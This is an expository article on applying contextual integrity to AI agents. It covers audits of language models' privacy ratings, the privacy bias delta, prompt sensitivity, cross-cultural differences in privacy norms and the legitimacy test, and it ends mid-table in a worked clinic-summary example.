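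Nissenbaum is also one of about fifty authors of a 2026 Google report, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, along with Shvartzshnaider, Mireshghallah and Jose Such, who also worked on the Valencia paper. Its abstract, on Google Research's page for Lillian Tsai, describes the approach as "inspired by" contextual integrity, the more modest label Duddu recommends. The report calls for agents to comply with social norms in all their actions, whereas the original theory covers only flows of information. An agent that deletes an email or accepts an offer for a keyboard may break a norm without revealing anything about anyone.

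## Measuring the privacy norms a model already holds

The tests described so far mostly mark a model's decisions as right or wrong. An audit instead measures the judgements about information flows that the model picked up in training. The training text includes news reports, medical papers and arguments on Reddit, and much of it implies that some people should know something and others should not. No developer wrote these judgements down, so auditors infer them from the model's answers to a very large number of similar questions.

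### How an audit works

Shvartzshnaider, Duddu and Lacalamita (2024), in *LLM-CI*, presented the first open-source framework for this. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate vignettes by combining different values of the five parameters.
2. Ask the model to rate each flow on a five-point scale, from "strongly unacceptable" to "strongly acceptable".
3. Ask again in other wordings.
4. Keep a rating only if most of the wordings produce it.

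The first step works best when only one parameter changes at a time. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), which mainly probes models' internal activations, has an example in which a coworker knows about Jordan's chronic illness. In each of five versions, a different person asks the coworker about it: a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Everything else stays the same, including Jordan's permission to share. If a model accepts sharing with the specialist but not with the journalist, the recipient must have made the difference.

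LLM-CI used two sets of vignettes from earlier surveys by Apthorpe and colleagues. The larger set has 6,912 information flows, which combine eight connected devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and about a dozen conditions. In a typical flow, a sleep monitor sends its owner's location to the local police if the owner has consented. The other set has 1,800 flows about children, from devices such as smart watches and toy robots, and is based on COPPA, the American rules on children's online privacy. As in the ChatGPT survey, some combinations are strange, such as a refrigerator that reports its owner's heart rate to an internet provider.

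Eight of the ten models were versions of Tulu 2, an open model. They had either 7 billion or 13 billion weights, with or without preference training and with or without quantisation. Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The other two were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. All ten are far behind current models, so the results are more useful for testing the method than for learning about today's assistants.

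Of roughly 889,000 answers, 9.93% were unusable. Some gave no opinion, on the grounds that the model was a language model. Some used points that weren't on the scale, such as "smoothly acceptable", and others requested more context. A request for context can be a sensible reply to a question about privacy, but the method discards it with the other unusable answers.

### Privacy bias and the privacy bias delta

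Shvartzshnaider and colleagues called the stable ratings "encoded norms", an awkward name because a model's ratings may not match anyone's expectations. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) instead uses the term *privacy bias*, defined as the appropriateness value of an information flow in a model's responses. The word "bias" does not imply a fault here. For example, a model that rates the sale of medical records "strongly unacceptable" has a privacy bias that most patients would welcome.

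If there is something to compare the rating with, the auditor can also calculate the *privacy bias delta*, its deviation from an expected value. An earlier version of the paper, by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, gives the formula:

*privacy bias delta = average over all flows of D(A, T)*

*A* is the appropriateness of a flow according to the model, *T* is the expected value, and *D* measures the distance between them. *T* may be a norm, a survey result or a statute. A distance of zero means the model matches the expected values, and any other result may signal a privacy violation. An auditor who has no *T* can still report the model's biases.

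In this invented example, an agent tells an employee's manager the employee's diagnosis, in confidence, to explain an absence. An auditor asks a model how acceptable this flow is, using five different wordings, and scores the answers from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). In a survey, also invented, office workers gave the same flow an average score of 2.4.

| Wording of the question (invented example) | Model's answer | Score |
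|---|---|---|
| "How acceptable is this?" | Somewhat unacceptable | 2 |
| "Rate the acceptability of this scenario." | Somewhat unacceptable | 2 |
| "To what degree is this acceptable?" | Somewhat acceptable | 4 |
| "Assess whether this is acceptable." | Somewhat unacceptable | 2 |
| "State how acceptable you find this." | Neutral | 3 |

Three of the five answers agree, so under a simple majority rule the model's privacy bias for this flow is 2. The difference from the survey is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, which makes the model slightly stricter than the office workers. If the rule requires two-thirds of the answers to agree, the auditor would drop the flow, because three out of five is 60%. If the auditor averages the answers instead, the model scores 2.6 and the difference is +0.2, so the model looks slightly more lenient than the office workers.

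In the 2024 paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu use both methods. They generally object to averaging a model's answers because it loses information about appropriateness, much as a survey average can hide a split population, so they apply a majority rule to the connected-device flows. But they calculate the delta on ConfAIde's 98 vignettes, whose expected values are survey averages, by averaging the model's answers over 27 versions of each vignette. This makes the two averages comparable, but it allows the loss of information that the majority rule was meant to prevent.

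Averaging over flows can hide errors too. If the differences keep their signs, a model that is two points too strict on half the flows and two points too lenient on the rest has a mean delta of zero. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that two of the Tulu models had mean deltas closer to zero than the others, and suggest that these models fit the expected values better. The average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, would be better evidence for that.

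### What the audits found

The models in LLM-CI seldom agreed with one another. The table counts the flows on which every model in a group gave the same majority answer:

| Models compared | Connected devices (6,912 flows) | Children's devices (1,800 flows) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight versions of Tulu 2 | 241 | 5 |
| All eight, plus GPT-4o-mini | 207 | 3 |
| All eight, plus Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0 |
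| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 2,519 | 1,107 |

The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Eight models are less likely than two to all give the same answer, and "somewhat unacceptable" counts as a mismatch with "strongly unacceptable". Llama's answers were mostly split between "somewhat unacceptable" and "somewhat acceptable", so part of its disagreement with Tulu may come from how it uses the scale. Still, the two models that agreed most often gave the same answer on only 36% of the connected-device flows.

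Some patterns recurred. Most models objected to a fitness tracker sending data to government intelligence agencies. Of the conditions tested, the owner's consent most reliably made a flow acceptable. Llama, for example, rated most of the fitness tracker's flows "somewhat unacceptable", but accepted most of them once the owner consented, unless the recipient was an intelligence agency. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that privacy laws such as the GDPR also emphasise consent. These models seem to have learned something close to the view of privacy as control, which Nissenbaum rejects.

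Four Tulu models rated using data from children's devices for contextual advertising as unacceptable, as did the people in the original survey. Unlike those people, the models also rated flows of this data as unacceptable when it would be deleted.

Model size sometimes reversed the answer. The 7-billion-weight Tulu models rated it "strongly unacceptable" for a fitness tracker to send its owner's heart rate to the immediate family in an emergency, while the 13-billion-weight models rated it "strongly acceptable". The smaller models' answer is a serious mistake, of the same kind as withholding an allergy from an emergency doctor. But LLM-CI also says that the answers on emergency heart-rate flows divided by preference training, and that models of both sizes without this training rated these flows unacceptable. The two descriptions can't both be right about sharing heart rate with the family,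 and the 2024 privacy bias paper repeats only the one about size.

The 2024 paper and its final version also conflict on GPT-4o-mini. In the 2024 paper, the model consistently rated flows as unacceptable if the data were for advertising or would be stored indefinitely. On the project page for the final version, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe its ratings of such flows as ranging from "somewhat acceptable" to "strongly acceptable". They do not explain the reversal, which could come from a different filter, an updated model or an error in one of the versions. Reviewers for the proceedings reproduced the final paper's results, which counts in favour of the later ratings, but neither version's result is a good reason to choose or avoid GPT-4o-mini.

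The statistical tests in LLM-CI show that preference training, quantisation and size each change the ratings, but not by how much. The *p*-values are as low as 10⁻³⁰⁵ for the comparison between the two sizes, but with thousands of flows even a slight shift can be statistically significant.

In the 2024 paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also hoped to learn about the models' training data, which companies rarely publish. They assumed that a model answers consistently when its training data contained the judgement in question. Their results make this doubtful, because models trained on similar data gave opposite answers. They reply that a model's size and treatment affect which aspects of the data it learns. If so, a consistent answer is weak evidence of what the data contained. The paper's final title no longer mentions training data, and Duddu has listed the question as open.

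### Three reasons for unstable answers

**Repeated sampling.** A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. When Shvartzshnaider and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, they got more unusable answers, and some ratings moved from "somewhat unacceptable" to "neutral" or "strongly unacceptable". They ran the audit at 0, as did the 2024 privacy bias paper, which made the answers repeatable except from quantised models. However, answers can still vary in products that run at a higher temperature. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which proposes keeping language models out of the final decision about a disclosure, also reports that models' judgements changed when the same prompt was repeated.

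**Paraphrase.** LLM-CI used eleven wordings of the question, ten of them written by ChatGPT, but tested GPT-4o-mini with only three wordings. On the connected-device flows, the median variance between wordings was between 0 and 0.5, depending on the model, and about a quarter of the flows had a variance between 0.5 and 1. A flow has a variance of 1 if half the answers are "somewhat unacceptable" and half are "somewhat acceptable". The wording therefore made little difference for most flows, but for a sizeable minority it could change whether the model judged the flow acceptable.

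All eleven wordings change only the question, not the vignette. The audit therefore cannot show whether a model would judge a flow differently if the recipient were "the boss" instead of "the manager", or if the tone were chattier, though users constantly vary both word choice and tone.

Models may favour an answer option because of its place in the list. LLM-CI did not test for this. In their 2024 privacy bias paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu put the five options in three random orders for each wording, giving 33 prompts per flow for the open models and nine for GPT-4o-mini. Every model's answers varied somewhat with the order. Those of GPT-4o-mini and the larger Tulu model with preference training varied least.

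Few other studies take these precautions. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues say that ConfAIde and PrivacyLens did not address prompt sensitivity, and that a carefully chosen prompt could make a model seem to agree with people more than it does. Among later benchmarks, IDP-Bench varied the wording of its questions, and the one by Guo and colleagues repeated each agent task.

The majority rule is a sensible response to unstable answers, but a simple majority is a weak requirement. With 33 prompts, 17 matching answers are enough, and the other 16 could all be at the opposite end of the scale. A two-thirds rule is safer, though it discards more flows. Both rules keep only the flows on which the model's answers are steady, but a user who asks about a discarded flow will still get an answer. An audit should report how many flows it discarded and which ones. If a model's answer about sending a diagnosis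 to a manager depends on how the question is phrased, that is one of the most useful things an auditor could learn about the model.

### The expected value is another stand-in

A delta is only as reliable as the expected value used to calculate it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu calculated deltas on only one data set, ConfAIde, which their own position paper criticises for its incomplete vignettes and its survey averages. A delta of zero on an incomplete vignette could mean that the model and the respondents filled in the missing details in the same way, or that they answered about different flows and happened to choose the same number.

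ConfAIde adds to the problem by asking the model how much *people* would agree that a flow meets their privacy expectations. LLM-CI had rejected this kind of question for an audit because it does not ask what the model itself rates as acceptable. The ConfAIde delta therefore measures how well a model predicts survey answers. A model might predict them well and still give quite different ratings when asked directly, as in the connected-device vignettes.

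Shvartzshnaider and Duddu acknowledge the first difficulty, and they designed the measure to work with any expected value. This is useful as long as the auditor names the value. An auditor could report that a model is 0.4 points stricter than a sample of office workers, but would need evidence that the office workers' average is a norm before saying that the model violates privacy norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also suggest applying the legitimacy test to the biases, which would let an auditor criticise a model's rating even where it matches the survey.

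Collecting new ratings from users would not necessarily produce a better expected value. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2025) had 94 people rate models' responses to 90 PrivacyLens scenarios for helpfulness and privacy. The participants agreed little with each other about identical responses. Five language models given the same task agreed closely with each other, but each correlated poorly with the participants. This is partly because no judge can agree with all the participants when they disagree with each other. But the poor correlation also means that an auditor should not use the consensus of several models as *T*, however stable it is.

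### Ratings and conduct

A model could rate a disclosure "strongly unacceptable" every time in an audit and still make that disclosure when working as an agent. An audit records a model's answers to questions about an information flow, but an agent has to notice the flow first. A vignette states the recipient and the condition in a single sentence, and the model only has to give a verdict. When an agent reports a sick day, the diagnosis is in one of many emails, nobody mentions privacy, and the user wants the message sent.

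PrivacyLens and the tests by Wen and colleagues both found a gap between how models answer and how they act, which suggests that this happens often. Both studies used older models, so the gap may be smaller now, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

Some newer benchmarks score a model's behavior instead of its ratings. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* places models in simulations with several actors and scores both whether they withhold information when norms forbid sharing and whether they share it when norms permit. CIMemories, which the security writer Bruce Schneier discusses in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, tests what a model discloses from memory. These tests come closer to what users care about, but they are worse at explaining failures, because a leak may mean that the model judged the flow acceptable or that it never considered whether it was.

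Auditors could separate these explanations by using the same flows for both kinds of test. They would collect a model's ratings over many wordings, then give an agent built on that model ordinary tasks in which each flow could occur. If the agent leaks mainly where the ratings are lenient, its developers need to change the model's judgements. If it leaks just as often where the ratings are strict, they need to get it to apply the judgements it already has. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend that companies use privacy bias to choose a suitable model for a context. For an agent, that advice depends on a link between ratings and conduct, which their audits did not test.

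## Norms that differ between cultures, communities and persons

An auditor who compares a model's ratings with those of office workers has to decide which workers to ask. A manager who asks a sick employee what is wrong may seem kind in one country and intrusive in another. Views on this may also differ between firms in the same city and between colleagues in the same office.

Under contextual integrity, countries and firms can have different privacy norms, but the two people at neighbouring desks can only have different preferences, because a norm has to be shared. Norms often allow for individual preferences. In the sick-day example, the transmission principle for the diagnosis is "if the employee chooses", so an employee who tells the manager about Crohn's disease and one who doesn't are both following the norm. A colleague may enjoy gossip, but that preference doesn't affect what the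 norm allows.

Communities within a country, such as congregations, sports teams and online forums, have their own norms if their members share expectations about who may know what. This makes an agent's job harder because most people belong to several communities, and a user's address reveals at most their country.

### Surveys across countries

*Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) surveyed 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about uses of personal data for research and public planning. Each person rated four of 33 vignettes for appropriateness on a seven-point scale. The vignettes combined four types of data (health, household energy use, smartphone location and social media) with different recipients and conditions. In one, a doctor's surgery tells patients that university researchers could use their records, without names or addresses, to study diseases,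 but only if the patient agrees.

The type of data made the most difference. Overall, people accepted uses of health data most readily, although many would call it the most sensitive of the four. The British were the most accepting, followed by the Spanish and then the Germans. (A summary of the study in PrivaCI describes the British answers as predominantly negative, but the published ratings show the reverse.)

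The countries ranked the flows differently, which matters more than their national averages. British respondents accepted uses of energy data about as readily as uses of health data, while Germans and Spaniards accepted uses of health data more readily than uses of energy data. Germans were relatively wary of public agencies, but less so when the agency wanted health data. A developer who made an assistant stricter about every flow in Germany would therefore get some flows wrong.

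Gerdon also tested a popular explanation of national differences, that people in individualist countries want more control over their data, and the results did not support it. Respondents in the UK, Germany and Spain hardly distinguished between opting in and opting out. If the explanation were right, the British should have preferred opting in much more strongly than the Spanish did, because the UK scores high on the individualism index used in the study, Germany in the middle and Spain low.

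Three countries are too few to find a better explanation. Gerdon also recruited from a commercial online panel, so the averages may not hold for whole populations. Like any survey averages, they are not yet norms. Other vignette studies have compared two countries, as in *A Cross Cultural Comparison of American and Dutch Privacy Attitudes*, or 25, as in *Citizens’ acceptance of data-driven political campaigning* (Vliegenthart, Vrielink and Dommett, 2024).

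Evidence from outside the West is scarcer, and the findings are mixed. Gerdon cites a 2021 study in which people in China were more willing to use contact-tracing apps than people in Germany or the United States. A 2017 experiment found that people from more collectivist backgrounds were relatively more accepting of data uses that benefit the public. But other studies found that individualism had no effect or the opposite effect.

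Behaviour can also be a poor guide to norms. Lili Dudas and colleagues at Penn State, whose work Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, describe young people in Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia who shared ChatGPT accounts for practical and financial reasons, and call these cases "impossible choices". It would be wrong to infer from this sharing that privacy mattered little to them, because a lack of money limited their options.

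### Disagreement within one country

People who work for similar causes can have opposing privacy norms. Glencora Borradaile and colleagues at Oregon State University interviewed 40 activists from 33 organisations about the technology they used. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, the discussion of this work suggested that some groups avoid privacy-protecting tools because they want to look open and legitimate, while others adopt them because they worry about surveillance. An agent that assumed all activists wanted secrecy would misjudge the groups that want to look open.

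It can also be unclear whose norm applies. Brad Stenger and Yuanyuan Feng interviewed seven college athletes about devices that track sleep, injuries and training. The athletes mostly talked about the data as their own, even though their coaches and teammates depended on some of it. They were more negative about sharing injury data than sleep or nutrition data. Seven interviews are too few to settle whether the norms belong to the athlete or the team, but they show why "the team's norm" may be hard to find.

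Differences between persons are larger still, and harder to interpret. Ece Gumusel and Sanfilippo surveyed 500 people about 96 scenarios involving language models. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that people's privacy evaluations depended most on how appropriate they found a flow, and varied substantially from person to person. The importance of appropriateness fits T1, though it would be odd for people to judge a flow inappropriate but good for privacy. The variation could mean that participants had different norms in mind, or that they agreed on the norm but had different tastes. The more than 1.2 million simulations based on the answers cannot resolve this, because they add no respondents.

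The theory behind the survey makes the two even harder to separate. Gumusel (2025), in *Multiverse Privacy Theory for Contextual Risks in Complex User-AI Interactions*, scores each action a user could take roughly like this:

*score = preference + security − risk + trust + demographic factors + contextual integrity*

Each term has an adjustable weight, so a strong enough preference can make up for a low contextual integrity score. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a person's preference could do this only if the norm left the decision to that person. Gumusel's simulation calculates the contextual integrity score itself from preference, security, trust, demographics and risk, so it uses no norms. The score correlates strongly with the total (0.81), largely because both are calculated from the same randomly generated numbers.

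It is better to ask people about the norm and their own preference separately. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) did this with 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read short scenarios and said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. In one scenario, a host in Brazil offers coffee late in the day. Of the Brazilians who answered, 80% said the norm was to accept, but only 20% said they would accept.

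People agreed least about norms in their own country. When a scenario was set there, the more popular answer received about 80% of the votes, compared with 88–91% when it was set elsewhere. For instance, everyone from a distant country who judged one American scenario said the norm was to avoid asking what people earn. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms seem more negotiable. This should worry benchmark builders, because labels from people who have never lived in a country may look more reliable than labels from people who have.

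### Models make societies look too similar

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' estimates with survey ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covers everyday norms in general rather than information flows. Its 150 scenarios place 15 kinds of behaviour, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, in ten situations. Each model estimated the average rating that people in a named society would give, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

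| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error within a society, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

If societies' survey averages for some behaviour typically differed from the average across all societies by one point, the models' estimates for those societies would typically differ from their own overall average by less than half a point. The low correlations mean that the models also predicted poorly which societies were stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest error within societies but the lowest correlation across them, so a model can estimate fairly well what people accept in general and still estimate poorly how one country differs from another.

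The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting. Eriksson and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for behaviour that people often object to as vulgar, possibly because writers discuss differences in norms about it more openly. Models could do well or badly on privacy norms. People write a good deal about whether it is rude to ask about salaries, but perhaps much less about which relative should hear first about an illness.

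Using the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. But in a further test with four societies, the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Using the local language also can't distinguish between countries that share it. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

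When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. Adding the user's country to the prompt would therefore help, but not enough, since the models underestimated the differences between countries even when the prompt named one.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of each society's participants were students. The high share of students probably doesn't explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out. Newer models may do better.

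An agent might instead pick up a community's norms by watching its members. *SCENE* (2026) tests this in simulated group chats, some of which expect formal address and others informal. Every model broke the formal norm more often than the informal one, by 27 to 44 percentage points, though the stronger models adapted to what they had seen. Formal address is not a privacy norm, but a model that relied on a similar default about what colleagues tell each other would miss the norm of a reserved workplace.

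### When a preference conflicts with a norm

Borah and colleagues also tested how models choose between a norm and a preference. In each scenario, two people interact, the norm comes from one person's country, and one or both of them would rather do something else. Five of the six models in the main test were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and the sixth was GPT-5.4-mini.

The models gave very different advice. Mistral almost always followed the norm, while Llama was the most willing to set it aside. In one Chinese wedding-planning scenario, the norm was to involve both families, but the people concerned preferred to plan privately. DeepSeek chose privacy every time, Llama and Qwen did so 44% of the time, and Mistral and OLMo never did.

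Borah and colleagues conclude that models hold to privacy norms more firmly than people do in casual settings. In their example, someone meeting another person for coffee in Canada can follow a personal preference and ask directly how busy the other person is, or follow the privacy norm and avoid personal questions. All the human participants chose to ask, compared with an average of 20% for the models.

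The single coffee example is weak evidence, especially as the study averaged only about 22 participants per scenario. It is also unclear how to read the example. The four similar examples listed with it give the norm first and the preference second. If this one follows the same order, it was the people who avoided personal questions.

### An illness in the family

Suppose a user's mother has cancer. In the user's community, families keep such news within the household until the patient decides to share it. The user's husband comes from a community whose members expect to be told right away so that they can help, and who take silence as an insult. The husband's aunt writes, "We haven't seen your mother lately. Is everything all right?" and the user asks an agent to reply.

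The user, writing through the agent, is the sender. The recipient is the aunt, the subject is the mother and the information type is a diagnosis. The two communities disagree about the transmission principle, with one holding that the aunt may know because she is family and the other that she may know only if the mother agrees.

The agent could follow any of the rules below. The last column swaps the two communities' norms, so that the user's community shares such news with relatives and the aunt's considers it improper to pass on.

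| Rule | User's community is reserved, aunt's is open | User's community is open, aunt's is reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the subject's norm | Don't tell | Tell |
| Follow the stricter norm | Don't tell | Don't tell |
| Follow the norm of the context | Unclear, as the two families differ | Unclear, as the two families differ |
| Ask the user | The user decides | The user decides |

Applying the subject's own norm favours the person who has to live with the consequences. But the agent has to know what that norm is, and the subject's community is weak evidence of it. She may no longer follow its customs, and people who do may disagree about what they require.

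Following the stricter norm guards against disclosures that can't be taken back, but it assumes that norms only forbid things. The aunt's community has a norm that *requires* telling, and silence breaches it, much as silence about an allergy breaches the norms of emergency medicine. If agents always followed the stricter norm, the most reserved community would also set the terms for everyone who dealt with it.

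**Following the norm of the context** works well where that norm is settled. If a nurse treating the mother asked about her diagnosis, neither family's customs about relatives would matter much. Borah and colleagues take the norm from the receiver's country, which makes sense for a guest in somebody's home, but here neither family is the host. The purposes of family life are more helpful, since an aunt who would drive the mother to her treatment has a better claim to know than one who would only spread the news.

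**Asking the user.** The user knows the aunt and can talk to the mother. But the information is about the mother, so the user's own preference shouldn't decide whether the agent shares it. The prompt should therefore be "Does your mother want her to know?" rather than "Share diagnosis?", which encourages the user to decide alone. Fitting the agent's decisions to its user would not solve this problem, because the mother may want something different.

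The agent should probably ask that question and meanwhile draft a reply that is true but reveals nothing, such as "Thank you for asking after her. I'll tell her you wrote." Both communities could accept the mother's agreement as sufficient, even if the aunt's community does not think it necessary. The delay does little harm unless the aunt needs to know soon, for example because she is about to bring a child with chickenpox to visit a patient whose treatment has weakened her immune system.

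### Relativism and a minimum standard of dignity

If privacy means following a community's norms, and two communities' norms differ, contextual integrity may seem to give no grounds for calling either set wrong. This charge of relativism is more serious when a norm does harm, as when a community expects a woman's relatives to read all her messages.

The legitimacy test in Nissenbaum's theory appeals to values such as autonomy and equality, which don't belong to any one community, so an evaluator can object to the reading of the messages. But the test doesn't specify how much weight these values should get against the purposes of a context, and communities may also disagree about the purposes of family life.

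According to PrivaCI, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin propose a minimum standard of respect for human dignity that holds in every context. They base it on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are able to do and be. There are ten core capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, emotions and practical reason. Under this standard, a flow is unjust if it pushes a person below the minimum threshold for any of them, even if it serves the purposes of the context.

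A gain in one capability cannot make up for such a loss in another. In an example from American employment, a flow of data supports workers' bodily health but may erode their affiliation, which includes being able to live among others without humiliation. If the workers were already close to the threshold for affiliation, the health benefit would not justify the flow.

Roemmich, Schaub and Martin argue that a universal standard is compatible with contextual integrity, even though the theory grew out of Walzer's idea of separate spheres, because Walzer's later writings accept minimum moral standards, such as human rights.

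In most families, their standard would not settle whether to tell the aunt, because the mother would stay well above every threshold whether or not the aunt knew. The standard would settle the matter if the aunt's relatives shunned people with the illness. The mother could then lose her place in the family if they were told, and their norm of openness would not justify telling them.

The ban on trade-offs is a problem when every option pushes somebody below a threshold. For example, neighbours may shun a patient with an infectious disease if the doctor reports it, but they may catch it if the doctor keeps it secret. The standard seems to rule out both choices, whereas an evaluator using Nissenbaum's less definite test can at least pick one.

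Roemmich, Schaub and Martin also want to add the standard to the theory as a transmission principle. It fits awkwardly there because communities can set transmission principles as they like. It would fit better in the legitimacy test, as a limit that no other consideration can override.

It may also be hard to agree on the thresholds. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise a history of the theory's reception in China by Alex Chanhou Lou of Cornell Tech, who asks whether privacy is mainly an individual right or a value embedded in collective relationships. Capabilities belong to individuals, so people who see privacy as collective may want to set the thresholds differently or reject them. Roemmich, Schaub and Martin have yet to work out a method for assessing how a flow affects people's capabilities. But even without one, an agent could apply a crude version of their standard by refusing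 to pass on information likely to get somebody beaten or thrown out of their home, whatever the local norm allows.

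## Norms that change, and the test of whether a new flow is legitimate

Privacy norms also differ between generations. In the mid-twentieth century, American doctors often told the family about a cancer diagnosis and kept it from the patient. Today most doctors and patients would call that a serious breach.

Norms are always changing, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out, but a contextual integrity analysis starts from a snapshot of the norms people hold at the time. The evaluator favours those norms by default, and a new flow can displace one only by doing better on the legitimacy test. The same test applies to the norms themselves. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a norm is legitimate insofar as it supports the ends and values of its context, and illegitimate insofar as it undermines them.

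Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider give the current procedure in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. The evaluator compares the flow with the norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the evaluator applies the legitimacy test.

### Whether the theory is too conservative

The norm of keeping a cancer diagnosis from the patient spared doctors a painful conversation but left patients unable to decide about their own treatment. Nissenbaum accepts that such norms exist, writing that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others" (quoted in Shvartzshnaider and Duddu).

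Nissenbaum answers that the test can expose this "tyranny of convention", and the cancer example supports her. A doctor who told a patient the truth in 1955 would have breached the norm, and that breach would have prompted a review of the norm itself. Telling the patient respects autonomy and serves the purposes of health care, since patients who know their diagnosis can take a sensible part in their treatment.

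But this answer relies on somebody breaking the norm. If software in 1955 had sent every woman's cancer diagnosis to her husband, it would have conformed to the norm, and under the glossary's procedure the analysis would have ended there. Prégent similarly points out that a practice reaches the moral evaluation only if the comparison flags it first. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) also objects to the theory's built-in conservatism. According to Prégent, the worry is about technology that reinforces long-standing injustices.

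van de Poel was responding to O'Neill (2022), in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, who wants to apply the theory to technology in general and defends a "principled presumptive conservatism". O'Neill's version includes a mechanism for re-evaluating existing norms and values, and in a 2023 reply O'Neill argues that it can balance caution against the need for change. Nothing in Nissenbaum's theory prevents this either, because T4 is a claim about norms as well as breaches. The procedure just gives nobody a reason to start. One could add a reason, for example by requiring a review of any norm that a company is about to have software apply to millions of people.

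Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), has nearly the opposite worry, that the theory would let norms change too easily in favour of companies. If courts adopted the theory as law, a company that lost a case could alter its practice slightly and try again. If it won, people would come to expect the practice, and the presumption would then protect it. Diamantis is predicting how judges would reason, not studying rulings, so the size of the danger is unknown. But the same mechanism troubles van de Poel, since the presumption favours whatever is established, whether by a powerful group a century ago or by a company last year.

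### An assistant sends a clinic a summary of a patient's chats

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes another objection, that the test gives too little guidance on whose values matter. The best way to judge this objection is to try the test on a new flow.

Suppose a woman books a clinic visit because she is always tired. For months she has talked to an AI assistant about her health and much else. The evening before the visit, the assistant sends the doctor a one-page summary of these chats. It mentions her poor sleep, the St John's wort she takes alongside a prescribed antidepressant (a risky combination), and her heavier drinking since her divorce. Clinics may soon face cases like this. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that Thalia Viranda and colleagues are exploring how voice assistants built on language models could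 fit into clinical work with older people at home.

| Parameter | The patient answers the doctor's questions | The assistant sends a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The assistant, on the patient's behalf |
| Recipient | The doctor | The doctor, and anyone else who can open the record |
| Subject | The patient | The patient, and people she mentioned, such as her former husband |
| Information type | Symptoms and habits she chooses to mention | A selection from months of chats |
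| Transmission principle | In confidence, with the patient deciding what to say | In confidence, under a permission she gave when she connected the assistant to the clinic |

The transmission principle has changed, even though the health information has stayed within health care. KC and colleagues hold that when a user asks for health advice, the norms permit the information to flow within that context. That doesn't settle the matter, because in the consulting room the patient decides question by question what to reveal, and she didn't have a doctor in mind when she told a chatbot about her drinking. The flow is therefore either a breach or a lacuna, and the test applies in either case.

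The first level concerns interests. The patient gains a great deal if the doctor notices the St John's wort, which the patient might not have thought to mention. She loses if the doctor reads about the drinking first and looks no further for a cause. The doctor saves time if the summary is accurate and wastes it otherwise. The company behind the assistant gains a foothold in health care, and a bigger one if the clinic sends results back. An insurer gains only if it can open the record, in which case the patient may pay more for insurance because of what she told the assistant.

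At the second level, the evaluator considers ethical and political values. The summary takes a decision away from the patient, which reduces her autonomy unless she saw and approved the text. It may also be unfair, because patients who can afford a good assistant would arrive better prepared, and those with a history of addiction or mental illness would have the most to fear from a doctor's first impression. The summary also adds to the power of a company that already holds the full chats.

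The third level depends partly on how patients respond. If they learn that their chats reach the clinic, some will stop asking the assistant about symptoms they find shameful. Suppose, for illustration, that summaries reveal a dangerous mix of medicines in 20 of every 1,000 patients and make 50 others stop asking such questions. The summaries probably do more good than harm if those 50 would have gone to a doctor anyway, but they may do more harm if the assistant had been persuading them to go.

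It also depends on what health care is for. If its main purpose is to cure disease, the doctor should have every relevant fact. If it should also respect the patient's choices, she should decide what goes in the summary. If preventing contagion comes first, the assistant might have grounds to report signs of tuberculosis even against her wishes. Prégent, drawing on James Rule, adds that one could describe American health care as a market whose main values include efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to patients quickly. A summary that shortens visits would easily meet that standard. But if the evaluator accepts whatever aims an institution currently pursues, the third level is no longer much of a test, so someone has to defend a view of what health care ought to do.

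| Version of the flow | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
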